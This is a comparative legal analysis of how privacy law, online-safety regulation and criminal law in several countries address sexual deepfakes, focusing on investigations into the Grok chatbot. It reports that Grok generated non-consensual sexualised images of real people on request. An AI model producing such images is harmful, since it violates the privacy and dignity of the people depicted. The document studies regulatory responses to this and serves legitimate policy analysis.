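Besides requiring consent, PIPEDA limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that could make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The companies could have offered the same service at a similar cost by building strong safeguards before launch.

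According to the findings, X Corp. did a privacy assessment of an earlier image model but did not update it to cover the current model, Grok Imagine, until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but did not separately assess the @Grok account, which it regarded as just another way to reach existing services. The commissioner disagreed because the account posts its pictures where everyone in a thread can see them. xAI had also rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk.

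The companies began their crisis response on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions, which the commissioner considered too slow. X Corp. later reported that its measures had cut violations by about half, but the commissioner pointed out that it was unclear what total had been halved. The reduction has since circulated as fact, including in Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, which omits that caveat.

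There is a similar problem with the 126 posts that X Corp. reported removing. The figure depends on how many people noticed a picture and complained, so it is a poor measure of how many pictures existed. xAI could give no figure for standalone Grok. A regulator cannot easily check whether a safeguard works if the company cannot count how often it fails.

The commissioner made five recommendations. The companies refused the first, which was to suspend Grok Imagine on all their products. They accepted the others:

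- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products, within six months;
- an annual audit of the safeguards by an independent third party, until the problem is fully resolved;
- evidence within six months that they actively look for sexual deepfakes that get past the safeguards;
- a progress report within three months on improvements that xAI was already exploring, such as clearer warnings to users.

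The companies also promised quarterly reports with supporting data. The commissioner welcomed these commitments but found the complaint well-founded and not resolved, because the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards worked.

The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, could do little about the refusal because he can only make recommendations. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), he called for the power to issue orders and impose fines. Bryant quotes him as saying of the suspension, "And I can't force them to do it." His remaining option is going to federal court, which he described as lengthy and expensive. No court has yet tested his reasoning about who is responsible for a user's request, and the companies still dispute his conclusions.

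### Britain, Ireland and the 61 authorities

The British and Irish regulators have the powers that Dufresne wants, but neither has yet finished its work on Grok.

| | Canada | United Kingdom | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 15 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 | Announced 17 February 2026 |
| Companies | X Corp. and xAI | X's Irish company and xAI | X's Irish company |
| Maximum fine | None for these breaches | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
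| Power to order changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position in early December 2026 | Well-founded, not resolved; commissioner monitoring | No published decision | No published decision |

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it would examine whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built appropriate safeguards into Grok (ICO, 2026). It stressed that it had not reached a view on whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls this route arguably more straightforward than Ofcom's investigation of X. The ICO's authority depends on the use of personal data, so it can examine standalone Grok without first deciding what type of online service Grok is.

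Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for X across the EU because X's European company is based there. It is examining whether X processed personal data lawfully, followed privacy by design and carried out the required risk assessment (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The announcement names only X's Irish company and covers images that people created and published on the X platform with Grok's functions. Pictures that users made privately in the separate Grok app appear to be outside the inquiry.

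Both regulators have been active on AI in the meantime. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten leading AI firms promised the ICO improvements in October. In November the Irish regulator persuaded X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relies on reporting by POLITICO. That episode concerned training data and settled nothing about the sexual images, but it shows that a regulator with the power to fine can sometimes get a quick result by asking.

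On 23 February 2026, 61 privacy authorities published a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people (ICO, *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks*, 2026). The statement covers "defamatory depictions" as well as intimate images, so it includes fakes that are not sexual (JOIC, *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, 2026). The authorities asked organisations to build in safeguards, be open about what their systems can do, remove harmful content quickly on request and protect children. They made no requests of the individuals who create the images, but noted that creating intimate images without consent can be a crime in many places.

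The statement is not binding. Its signatories said they aim to share information about their approaches, as far as their laws allow, but did not commit to joint enforcement. They include the British, Irish and federal Canadian regulators and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. No US agency signed, and the only Australian signatory is the Queensland state information commissioner's office.

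### When the tool has no company behind it

The GDPR's preamble already addresses the argument that X Corp. and xAI made in Canada. It states that the Regulation still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for personal or household use of data. A company can therefore owe duties to the woman in the picture even if its customer does not.

This closes much of the gap for hosted services, which matter because they make abuse easy. Grok took requests that users typed as replies to a post, and many of the people who asked it for sexualised images would probably not have installed and configured a model of their own. But if a determined abuser does install one, the facts the Canadian commissioner relied on no longer apply. Only the user collects the photograph, hosts the tool and receives the result. A developer who released the model two years earlier has never handled the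 victim's picture and may have no way to stop people using the model.

Regulators can more easily reach someone who adapts a model to produce images of one particular woman. He has used her photographs for training, and he may be publishing information about her if he posts the adapted model for anyone to download. The European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. An EU regulator could combine that opinion with *Buivids* to treat the uploader as a controller, though no court has confirmed this reading. In Canada or Australia, privacy law would normally not cover an uploader who makes no money from the model, and the regulator would have to turn to the website that hosts the file.

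Regulators can also hold a company responsible only if they can find it and make it comply. X has offices, subscribers and a reputation to protect, while the operator of an anonymous site may have none of these. The tools most useful to abusers often have anonymous operators.

### Proposals to narrow the exemption

When the EU was drafting the GDPR, its national privacy regulators proposed a more flexible test. In 2013 their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, listed five questions for deciding whether an activity was personal:

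1. Does the person share the data with an indefinite number of people, or with a limited circle of friends, family and acquaintances?
2. Do the data concern people who have no personal or household relationship with the person posting them?
3. Do the scale and frequency suggest a professional or full-time activity?
4. Are several people acting together in an organised way?
5. Could the activity harm people, including by intruding on their privacy?

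The last question would make a large difference in cases of sexual deepfakes, because it would let a regulator consider the harm even if the audience was small. Legislators did not adopt the list. They kept the old directive's short wording and explained in the preamble that personal activity could include correspondence and social networking.

A narrower proposal would keep the exemption but exclude named conduct from it, such as making or sharing an intimate deepfake without consent. This would give regulators and the public a clearer rule than a five-part test. But every jurisdiction would have to change its legislation, and lawmakers in Canada and Australia would first have to extend the privacy regulator's role to people who are not in business.

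The main objection is that regulators would end up policing private life, and existing cases give it some weight. Ryneš was the victim of a series of attacks, and the regulator acted against him after a question from a suspect. In 2020 a Dutch court applied the GDPR to a grandmother who had posted pictures of her grandchildren on social media, and ordered her to take them down at their mother's request. SCL's *Buivids*, a commentary on the 2019 ruling, calls the Court's approach illogical because it depends on the size of the audience rather than the purpose, even though huge numbers of people share holiday photographs openly. Regulation would also cover harmless uses of AI. Van der Sloot observes in *Regulatory challenges for deepfake technologies* that people increasingly make deepfakes for domestic and satirical purposes.

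Losing the exemption does not make an activity unlawful, which answers part of the objection. In *Ryneš*, the Court pointed out that regulators could still consider a homeowner's interest in protecting his family and property. The SCL commentary prefers a test based on purpose, but that test might exempt a man who posts a fake nude of his ex-wife out of spite, because his purpose is personal.

Enforcement inside the home is the harder problem. To find a picture that someone has made and kept, an official would have to search that person's phone, and a privacy regulator is an odd choice for that job. Police already search phones under warrants and rules that protect suspects, though van der Sloot doubts that they can cope with the number of sexual deepfakes. The case for narrowing the exemption is therefore stronger for pictures shared in semi-private groups, where recipients can report them,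 than for pictures that never leave a device.

### The four cases before a privacy regulator

A man who keeps a sexual deepfake of his colleague on his phone is probably exempt from data protection law in the EU and the UK, and Canadian and Australian privacy laws do not apply to him. In the UK, if he copied her staff photograph from their employer's internal files without permission, he may have committed the offence of unlawfully obtaining personal data, which the ICO can prosecute. If he used a commercial site to make the deepfake, a regulator could investigate the site, but the colleague would have to know about the picture before she could complain.

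Sending a generated image to a closed group chat makes the exemption harder to apply in Europe. Five close friends look like a limited circle, while 200 workmates or pupils look more like the public, but the EU's Court of Justice has not said where the limit lies. The Spanish fine over the Almendralejo images, which circulated through messaging apps, suggests that at least one regulator will act against this kind of sharing. In Canada and Australia, the size of the group is irrelevant.

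The teacher is in a much better position with a privacy regulator than with a consumer agency. The fake video is information about the teacher, and the pupil lost the personal-use exemption in the EU and the UK by posting it publicly. The teacher can ask the platform to erase the video and complain to the regulator if the platform refuses. If the pupil claims the video is satire, the regulator has to weigh privacy against free expression. It may also be unwilling to penalise a child. A Canadian or Australian regulator could investigate only the companies involved.

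A voice is personal data, just as a face is, so a stranger who uses a cloned voice on a fake profile cannot rely on the European exemption for personal use if anyone can view the profile. The regulator would still have to find out who he is. Canadian and Australian privacy laws do not cover him because he earns nothing, but the company that cloned the voice may well do business in those countries. It would then have to explain how it obtained consent from the person whose voice it copied, which X Corp. and xAI failed to do in Canada.

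## Online-safety regulators and the types of service they cover

Ofcom, unlike Britain's privacy regulator, had to decide what kind of service Grok was before it knew how far it could investigate. Online-safety regulators have authority over certain types of service, which legislators chose mostly with social networks in mind. On a social network, one person posts something and others see it, whereas an AI tool may make a picture and give it to only one person.

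### The three categories in the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A search service lets people search more than one website or database.

Part 3 of the Act places the heavier duties on user-to-user and search services, which must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and give people a way to complain. Part 5 requires publishers of pornography to use age checks that keep children out, but it does not protect adults whose faces appear in the pornography.

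A standalone chatbot comes under the UK's Online Safety Act only if it searches the web or can generate pornography, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). The search rules cover answers it finds online but not pictures it makes without searching, and the pornography rules require only age checks. The Act therefore treats the three ways of reaching Grok differently.

| Route | Type of service | What the Act covers |
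|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account | Part of X, a user-to-user service | Pictures posted in public threads |
| Grok on X | Part of X, a user-to-user service | Pictures that users share; much less while a picture stays private |
| Standalone Grok | Possibly a search service and a publisher of pornography | Answers based on web searches, and age checks for pornography |

The @Grok account is the easiest of these to classify. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) quotes Ofcom's position that a chatbot is a user-to-user service if people can share its output with other users, even if the chatbot is only one part of a larger site. The Act also covers content that a user generates with an automated tool, which fairly describes a picture made by typing a request to @Grok. This weakens any argument by X that xAI, rather than X's users, posted the pictures, even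 though the Act does not treat a bot as a user if the platform's provider controls it.

Grok on X is a harder case because it first creates the image in a private conversation. X must still manage the risk of people using its service to commit "priority offences", crimes that platforms must work to prevent. In January 2026 these included sharing an intimate image without consent but not creating one, so Simmons & Simmons expected Ofcom's investigation to leave out the creation of the images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds creating and requesting such images to the list, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Once that change takes effect, X will have to manage the risk of people using its service to create these images, even if nobody shares them.

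On 3 February 2026, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, though it was still considering a case against xAI over age checks. Ofcom could therefore act if children could reach pornography on the service, but not if an adult used it to make an illegal image of a child. Police could prosecute the adult, but no online-safety rule required xAI to prevent the offence.

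### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The case concerns X's systems as a whole, so Ofcom does not have to prove that particular pictures were illegal and penalise X for each one.

Platforms' duty to assess the risk of illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, shortly before the @Grok account gained the ability to edit pictures. Platforms must also carry out a new assessment before significantly changing their service. Ofcom could therefore ask what X did to assess the risk before the July upgrade and before it put an "Edit Image" button on other people's photographs in December.

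In February and March, Ofcom ran what it called a behavioural audit of X and Grok on X, using accounts and devices that it managed (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case by setting aside the duties that specifically protect children, without making any finding on them. Ofcom had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a verified adult user could still open age-restricted pornography on X. X had since fixed this problem, which Ofcom said was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

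Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X but kept the duties that cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. It also promised another update by the end of 2026. By early December it had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against X. The company would then be able to reply before a final decision, so a fine before 2027 is very unlikely.

### What Parliament did in the Crime and Policing Act

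The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence of supplying nudification tools and makes three main changes to Ofcom's role. But most of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers choose (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*), and some of its provisions have no effect until ministers write further rules.

The power over chatbots is in a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which lets the technology secretary make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so the power applies whether or not users can see each other's posts. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explains that ministers could also give Ofcom powers over these services similar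 to its existing ones, including enforcement and information gathering.

Ministers can act faster this way than through another Act. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, so it has handed ministers most of the decisions about which chatbots to cover and what they must do. The power also covers only illegal conduct. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) notes that it would not cover dangerous but legal material. Nor would it cover a fake that humiliates someone without breaking the law.

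The second change is a deadline for removing intimate images. Platforms already had to take illegal content down "swiftly", but they must now have systems that remove a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours (Hanson, 2026, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*). Search engines must stop showing the image in results within the same time. The UK duty concerns a company's systems, so one missed image may not be enough for Ofcom to act.

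The duty covers user-to-user and search services. A site that publishes only its own fakes may fall outside both categories, and a standalone chatbot usually does. The government's announcement, *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, mentions planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that may be beyond the Act's reach.

The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, also promised in that announcement that victims would have to report an image only once. This depends on a register of intimate images that platforms could use to recognise copies. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says ministers must designate a body to run the register, and gives the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, as an example. After an evaluation, ministers may impose duties on internet companies by regulation. Until they do, victims may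 have to report the same image to each platform separately.

The third change is criminal liability. Anyone who receives a final Ofcom decision that includes a requirement to remove intimate images, and fails to comply, commits an offence. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, warns that technology executives could face prison. That could happen only after Ofcom had investigated, issued a provisional notice, considered the reply and made its order, and the company had then disobeyed. The order would usually go to the company, so prosecutors would have to connect an individual executive to the failure.

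| Provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power to regulate AI services | No effect on any chatbot until ministers make regulations |
| 48-hour removal | Amendments that fit it into the Online Safety Act in force since 29 June; ministers can define a valid report by regulations; Ofcom's codes need updating |
| Register of intimate images | Provisions on reporting and registration in force since 29 June; new duties on platforms need regulations |
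| Liability for ignoring Ofcom's order | Arises only after a final decision by Ofcom |

### The September deadline for platforms

In May 2026, without waiting for the new Act, Ofcom added hash matching, which detects copies of known intimate images, to its codes of practice. These codes describe how platforms can meet their existing duties. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned that platforms in scope had until 30 September to introduce hash matching or show that another method worked equally well.

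Ofcom recommends a database called StopNCII.org. A victim creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on her own device and submits only the fingerprint. Participating platforms compare uploads with the database. If an upload matches, the platform must judge whether the content is illegal, so removal under the codes is not automatic.

The system works well for a real photograph that an ex-partner threatens to post, because the victim often has a copy to submit. It works less well for a deepfake she has never seen, because the database can match only pictures that someone has found and submitted.

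Early results are modest. By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services that it considered high-risk, and several were adding StopNCII's system, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). It had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. Several other services had blocked visitors from the UK, which reduces the number of British viewers but leaves the images available elsewhere.

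### The tiers of the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also bases its duties on the type of service, but it sorts services into tiers and adds duties at each one. The table lists the tiers that matter most for deepfakes.

| Tier | Which services belong | Main duties | Does an image generator fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Those that store information users provide | Accept reports of illegal content, decide on them and give reasons for removals | Perhaps, if it stores users' pictures |
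| Online platform | Hosts that also spread users' information to the public | Handle complaints about decisions; give priority to approved expert reporters | Only if it has something like a public gallery |
| Very large online platform | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them | Assess and reduce risks to society; undergo independent audits | Mainly when it is part of such a platform |

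A tool that only generates images fits the DSA's categories poorly. The DSA defines a host as a service that stores information provided by its users, but the user of such a tool provides a photograph and a prompt, and the company's model makes the picture. If the site returns the picture and keeps no copy, it may store nothing that a victim could ask it to remove. It also does not spread anything to the public, so the DSA's platform duties do not apply.

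Treating these tools as hosts would also disadvantage victims, because the DSA protects hosts from liability for users' illegal content until they know about it. A nudification site could try to claim that protection for images its own software produced.

Grok on X does not have this problem because X is designated as a very large platform. The preamble to the EU's AI Act confirms that an AI system built into such a platform comes under the DSA's risk-management rules. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. It also widened an earlier investigation of X's recommender systems, which choose the posts users see, because X was switching to one based on Grok (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, 2026). While the Commission's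 case is open, national regulators cannot bring their own DSA cases over the same suspected breaches.

Vergnolle examined the risk reports that X must publish each year. None of the three that X had produced mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because each version was either part of X's service or a system related to it.

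Her argument matters most for standalone Grok. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks from their service and "its related systems". If the Commission agrees that Grok qualifies in all its versions, X could not avoid responsibility by putting the image tool in another app. The "Edit Image" button supports that reading, because it took users from a photograph on X straight to standalone Grok. xAI could reply that the app also serves people who have never used X, and that X's duty should not extend to every company in the group.

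Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the outcome of the Commission's Grok investigation would test the DSA, so the Commission had not reached a decision by then. It has been slow in similar cases. On the same day, it published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements in proceedings opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. If the Grok case takes as long to reach this stage, preliminary findings will come in the second half of 2028.

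### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has no federal online-safety regulator. On 10 June 2026, a day before the privacy commissioner published his findings on Grok, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission with authority over social media and chatbots. Because the bill lists chatbot services as a separate category, the commission could regulate Grok without first determining whether its users can see one another's pictures.

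According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the bill covers seven types of harmful content, including intimate content communicated without consent. Social media services would have to make that content inaccessible, and the government explicitly includes deepfake sexual images. According to the law firm Blakes, the deadline would be 24 hours after the operator identifies the content. The British and American limits are 48 hours, but they run from when the content is reported.

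Chatbot services would not have the 24-hour duty. They would have to reduce the risk of their chatbots communicating harmful content, publish safety plans and intervene if a user talks about suicide. It is unclear whether the first of these duties would cover a sexual deepfake that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The government could argue that the chatbot communicated the picture to that person without the victim's consent, but an operator might answer that nobody else received it.

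The Commission would have stronger powers than the privacy commissioner. It could order companies to comply and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. It would also take complaints about intimate images when a platform's response was inadequate, making it more like Australia's eSafety Commissioner than Ofcom.

When Blakes described the bill in June, it still had two readings to complete in the House of Commons and three in the Senate. If it passes, its duties will begin only when the government issues an order. Regulations will determine which social media and chatbot services it covers, so the bill alone does not establish that Grok or a small nudification site would have to comply.

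### Private messages, closed groups and one-to-one chats

Private messages are a common way to share a fake with people who know the victim, and the laws treat them unevenly.

The Online Safety Act covers messaging apps because one user can encounter what another sends, but it exempts email, text messages and live one-to-one voice calls. Ofcom's codes may not recommend software that scans content people communicate privately. Whether a message counts as private depends on how many people can see it, whether access is restricted and how easily others can pass it on. Ofcom has named instant messaging as a focus of its work on hash matching, but this limit makes it easier for its codes to recommend the technology for open channels and very large groups than for a chat among friends.

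The DSA's preamble excludes private messaging from the definition of an online platform because the sender decides who receives each message. Public groups and open channels can still count as platforms. A group that people must be admitted to is public only if the service admits them automatically. Canada's previous online-harms bill, C-63, left private messaging features out of its duties. The government's summary of Bill C-34 does not address them.

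The main technical objection to wider coverage concerns encryption. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted service cannot read messages, so any comparison with a list of known images would have to happen on the user's phone before the app encrypts the message. Critics argue that once phones can check private pictures against a list, a government could demand that companies add other material to it. Apple announced such a system for child sexual abuse material in 2021 and abandoned it the following year after objections of this kind. In 2023 WhatsApp and Signal opposed a power in the Online Safety Act that could require scanning for the same material, and said they would not weaken their encryption to comply. The government kept the power but said Ofcom could use it only if suitable technology existed.

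Scanning also raises a free-expression objection, which would apply even without encryption. Adults lawfully send each other intimate pictures, and software cannot tell from the image whether the person in it agreed. People may also say less in private if they think a company is checking. Using lists reduces the risk to lawful pictures, because the software looks only for pictures that someone has already submitted and a person can review a match. Some risk remains, since someone could submit a lawful picture.

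These objections are much weaker against a duty to act on reports. A group member already has the picture in readable form and can send it to the operator without breaking encryption. The operator can then close the account that shared it, even if it cannot delete copies that members have saved. But the members may be the abuser's friends and may not report the picture. Scanning also offers less against sexual deepfakes of adults than its supporters might hope, because a newly made picture is not on any list of known images. The case for covering closed groups through reports is therefore much stronger than the case for scanning them.

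### The four cases before an online-safety regulator

Online-safety regulators cannot act on a sexual deepfake while it stays on the phone of the man who made it, because no service is carrying it. They can only examine the tool he used. If he used Grok on X, Ofcom and the European Commission could examine how X managed the risk. If he used a standalone chatbot, Ofcom would have to wait for regulations under the new power, and the Commission would need to connect the chatbot to a very large platform. If he ran a model on his own computer, there would be no service to regulate.

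Once he sends the picture to a closed group chat, British law helps the colleague more than EU law. The messaging app is a user-to-user service with duties to remove illegal content, so a recipient's report could start the removal process. Ofcom would not rule on her picture, but repeated failures by the app would be evidence against it. In the EU, the chat is probably too private for the platform duties to apply. Under Bill C-34, as the government describes it, she could complain to the new Commission if the app was a regulated social media service and the rules extended to private groups.

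The teacher has better options in the EU, where the DSA's reporting system covers anything that breaks EU or member state law, including defamation. The teacher can report the racist video, and the platform must decide whether to remove it and let the teacher challenge the decision. Ofcom's 48-hour rule does not apply because the video is not intimate, and its other rules help only if the video amounts to a criminal offence. Bill C-34's list includes content used to bully a child but has no equivalent for adults, so the teacher would have to argue that the video foments hatred.

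A woman whose face and voice appear on a stranger's profile has her best chance of a remedy in the EU, where she can report the profile as a breach of her privacy rights. In the UK, impersonation alone is not on the list of offences that platforms must prevent. The UK's Online Safety Act also does not cover what the stranger says in live one-to-one calls using her cloned voice.

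## Criminal law on sexual deepfakes: making, keeping, sharing and threatening

If an offence covers what someone did, prosecutors can pursue them without showing that they run a business or that a chatbot counts as a platform. Legislators have criminalised five acts: making a sexual deepfake, asking someone else to make one, keeping it, sharing it and threatening to share it. Of the 13 legal systems compared below, 12 punish sharing, but five have no offence covering someone who makes a deepfake and shows it to nobody.

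### Maximum sentences for each act

The table gives prison terms for fakes of adults, which are maximums unless marked as minimums. Separate laws, usually with heavier penalties, cover sexual pictures of children. A dash means there is no specific offence, though general laws on harassment or blackmail may apply. Most of the prison terms come from *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly.

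| Place | Making | Requesting | Keeping | Sharing | Threatening to share | In force or enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months | – | 6 months; 2 years with certain motives | 2 years | Sharing and threats January 2024; making and requesting February 2026 |
| South Korea | 7 years | – | 3 years | 7 years | At least 1 year | Current version October 2024 |
| Australia, federal | – | – | – | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made it | – | September 2024 |
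| Victoria | 3 years | – | – | 3 years | 3 years | July 2023 |
| New South Wales | 3 years | – | – | 3 years | 3 years | Creation offences enacted 2025 |
| South Australia | 2 years | – | – | 2 years | 1 year | Enacted by August 2026 |
| United States, federal | – | – | – | 2 years | 18 months | May 2025 |
| Texas | 1 year | – | – | 1 year | 6 months | September 2023, widened in 2025 |
| Florida | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, if he means to share it maliciously | 5 years | – | Sharing 2022; the rest 2025 |
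| Canada | – | – | – | 10 years | 10 years | 2026 |
| Netherlands | 1 year | – | 1 year | 2 years | – | Current version July 2024 |
| Ireland | – | – | – | 7 years; 12 months for a lesser offence | 7 years | February 2021 |
| Northern Ireland | Planned | Planned | – | Planned | Planned | Not yet law in August 2026 |

A country with a longer maximum sentence does not necessarily punish more kinds of conduct. Canada has the longest maximum sentence for sharing but no offence of making, while England punishes making with a maximum of only six months. Australia's constitution gives the federal parliament power over telecommunications, so the federal offence covers sending a fake by phone or internet, and the states decide whether to punish the person who makes it.

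Existing law can sometimes cover AI. In 2023 an Amsterdam court convicted a man over a pornographic deepfake of a television presenter, under a sexual-image offence whose wording did not mention deepfakes.

Northern Ireland's justice minister intends to add the new offences to a sentencing bill. The Assembly's justice committee warned her in a letter, *Deepfake Amendment* (2026), that a free-standing offence might fall outside the bill's scope, in which case members could not debate it.

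### Intent to harm or lack of consent

A law that requires intent to harm may apply to a man who shares a sexual deepfake to humiliate the woman in it, but not to one who shares the same deepfake to make his friends laugh.

English law has one sharing offence that doesn't depend on motive and two more serious ones that do. A person commits the basic offence by sharing the picture without the consent of the person shown and without reasonably believing that they consented, even if they shared it as a joke. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, one of the more serious offences requires "the intention of causing B alarm, distress or humiliation", where B is the person shown, and the other covers sharing for sexual gratification.

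The federal offence in the United States falls between the two approaches. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors must prove that publishing the fake either "is intended to cause harm" or "causes harm, including psychological, financial, or reputational harm". A man who meant no harm can therefore be guilty if the woman suffers. But if she never finds out and nobody she knows has seen the picture, it may be hard to prove either intent or harm. Prosecutors must also show that she did not consent to publication, and that what the picture shows is neither a matter of public concern nor something she had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

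Ireland reserves its seven-year maximum sentence for people who intend harm or are reckless about causing it. The lesser offence does not require such intent or recklessness, but the prosecution must show that the image seriously interfered with the victim's peace and privacy or caused alarm, distress or harm.

South Korea's experience shows why motive requirements in these laws matter. Until October 2024, making a sexual deepfake there was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, so a suspect could claim he had made it for himself. Legislators then removed that condition and also made it a crime to keep or watch such material. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team at the Seoul police, told The Korea Times that many young suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment to share among friends (*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, 2026). If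 prosecutors had to prove that such suspects meant to humiliate someone, they would lose many of those cases.

An offence based only on lack of consent risks covering too much. England addresses this with a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the defendant must prove. Someone who tests whether a new AI model will undress a photograph of a real person might rely on it, but the Act gives no examples. Within two years, ministers must review how the defence works.

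### What counts as intimate

The definition of an intimate image decides whether the Grok pictures of women in bikinis were crimes at all.

The US federal offence covers the same short list of uncovered body parts and explicit acts as the platforms' removal duty, so it does not cover a fake of a colleague in her bra unless the fake shows a nipple or a sexual act.

The English list is longer. It includes "exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts", and the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* treats them as exposed if only underwear covers them, if they are "visible through wet or otherwise transparent clothing", or if a small object or digital blur hides them. The list also covers anything that a reasonable person would consider sexual, even if the person shown is dressed. It excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding. A fake of someone in lace underwear is therefore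 intimate, while one of someone in an ordinary bikini probably isn't, because people ordinarily see bikinis on beaches. A transparent bikini or a sexual pose could make the picture intimate. The creation offence, which took effect after the Grok surge, may not cover some of the most common images from it.

South Korea's offence covers material edited in a form that could arouse sexual desire or cause shame. It has no list of body parts, so it can include a suggestive picture of a fully dressed woman. This protects more victims but makes it harder for people to know whether posting a joke would be a crime.

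None of these three definitions expressly covers a picture that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf. Australia's Online Safety Act, which the country's online-safety regulator enforces mainly through civil powers, does cover such pictures. If a person consistently wears religious or cultural dress in public, the Act treats an image of her in private "without that attire" as intimate. In 2025 a committee of the British House of Commons recommended something similar for England, but the creation offence that took effect in 2026 uses the older list. The argument against adding such images is that one list would have to serve many communities, and a defendant might not know what the clothing meant to the victim. Requiring that he knew she always wore it would meet much of that objection.

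The definitions also differ on realism. The US offence requires that a reasonable person find the fake "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", so a crude fake could fall outside it. The English creation offence requires only that the image "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film", which excludes drawings but allows for some flaws. An unconvincing fake can still hurt someone. In the first case to end in a conviction under the US Act, the victim could tell that videos of her were fake because they looked glossy and the body did not match hers, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. The defendant pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide how much these flaws mattered.

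### How England moved from sharing to creation

England's 2015 offence of disclosing private sexual photographs required intent to cause distress. It also excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, which left out deepfakes. The sharing offences that replaced it on 31 January 2024 cover a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. This wording includes deepfakes, but making one was still legal.

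In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed making it an offence to create a sexual deepfake, but only if the person meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or sought sexual gratification. The proposal fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then introduced the *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill*, which would have covered making and soliciting fakes and let courts order offenders to delete their copies.

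The new Labour government announced its own offences in January 2025. It first planned to put them in the Crime and Policing Bill, but moved them into a data bill that was further advanced, as Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains. That bill became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* in June 2025, but ministers did not bring its deepfake offences into force until 6 February 2026, after the Grok surge.

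A person commits the creation offence by intentionally making an image that appears to show an adult in an intimate state, without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The offence does not require sharing the image or any particular motive. Editing a real photograph counts only if the edit adds a person or something intimate that the original did not show. Changing the background of a genuine nude is therefore not a creation offence, although sharing the result may be a different offence.

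The request offence applies even if nobody makes the picture, and wherever in the world the person receiving the request is. It was written for people who ask strangers online to make fakes for them. It is less clear whether it covers requests to a chatbot, because the Act refers to a request directed to a person, or available to people. If a chatbot produces the picture, the user has probably created it. If the chatbot refuses a private request, the user may have committed neither the creation offence nor the request offence, since no person received the request and English law does not generally punish attempts at offences that only magistrates' courts can try. A court could interpret the Act more broadly.

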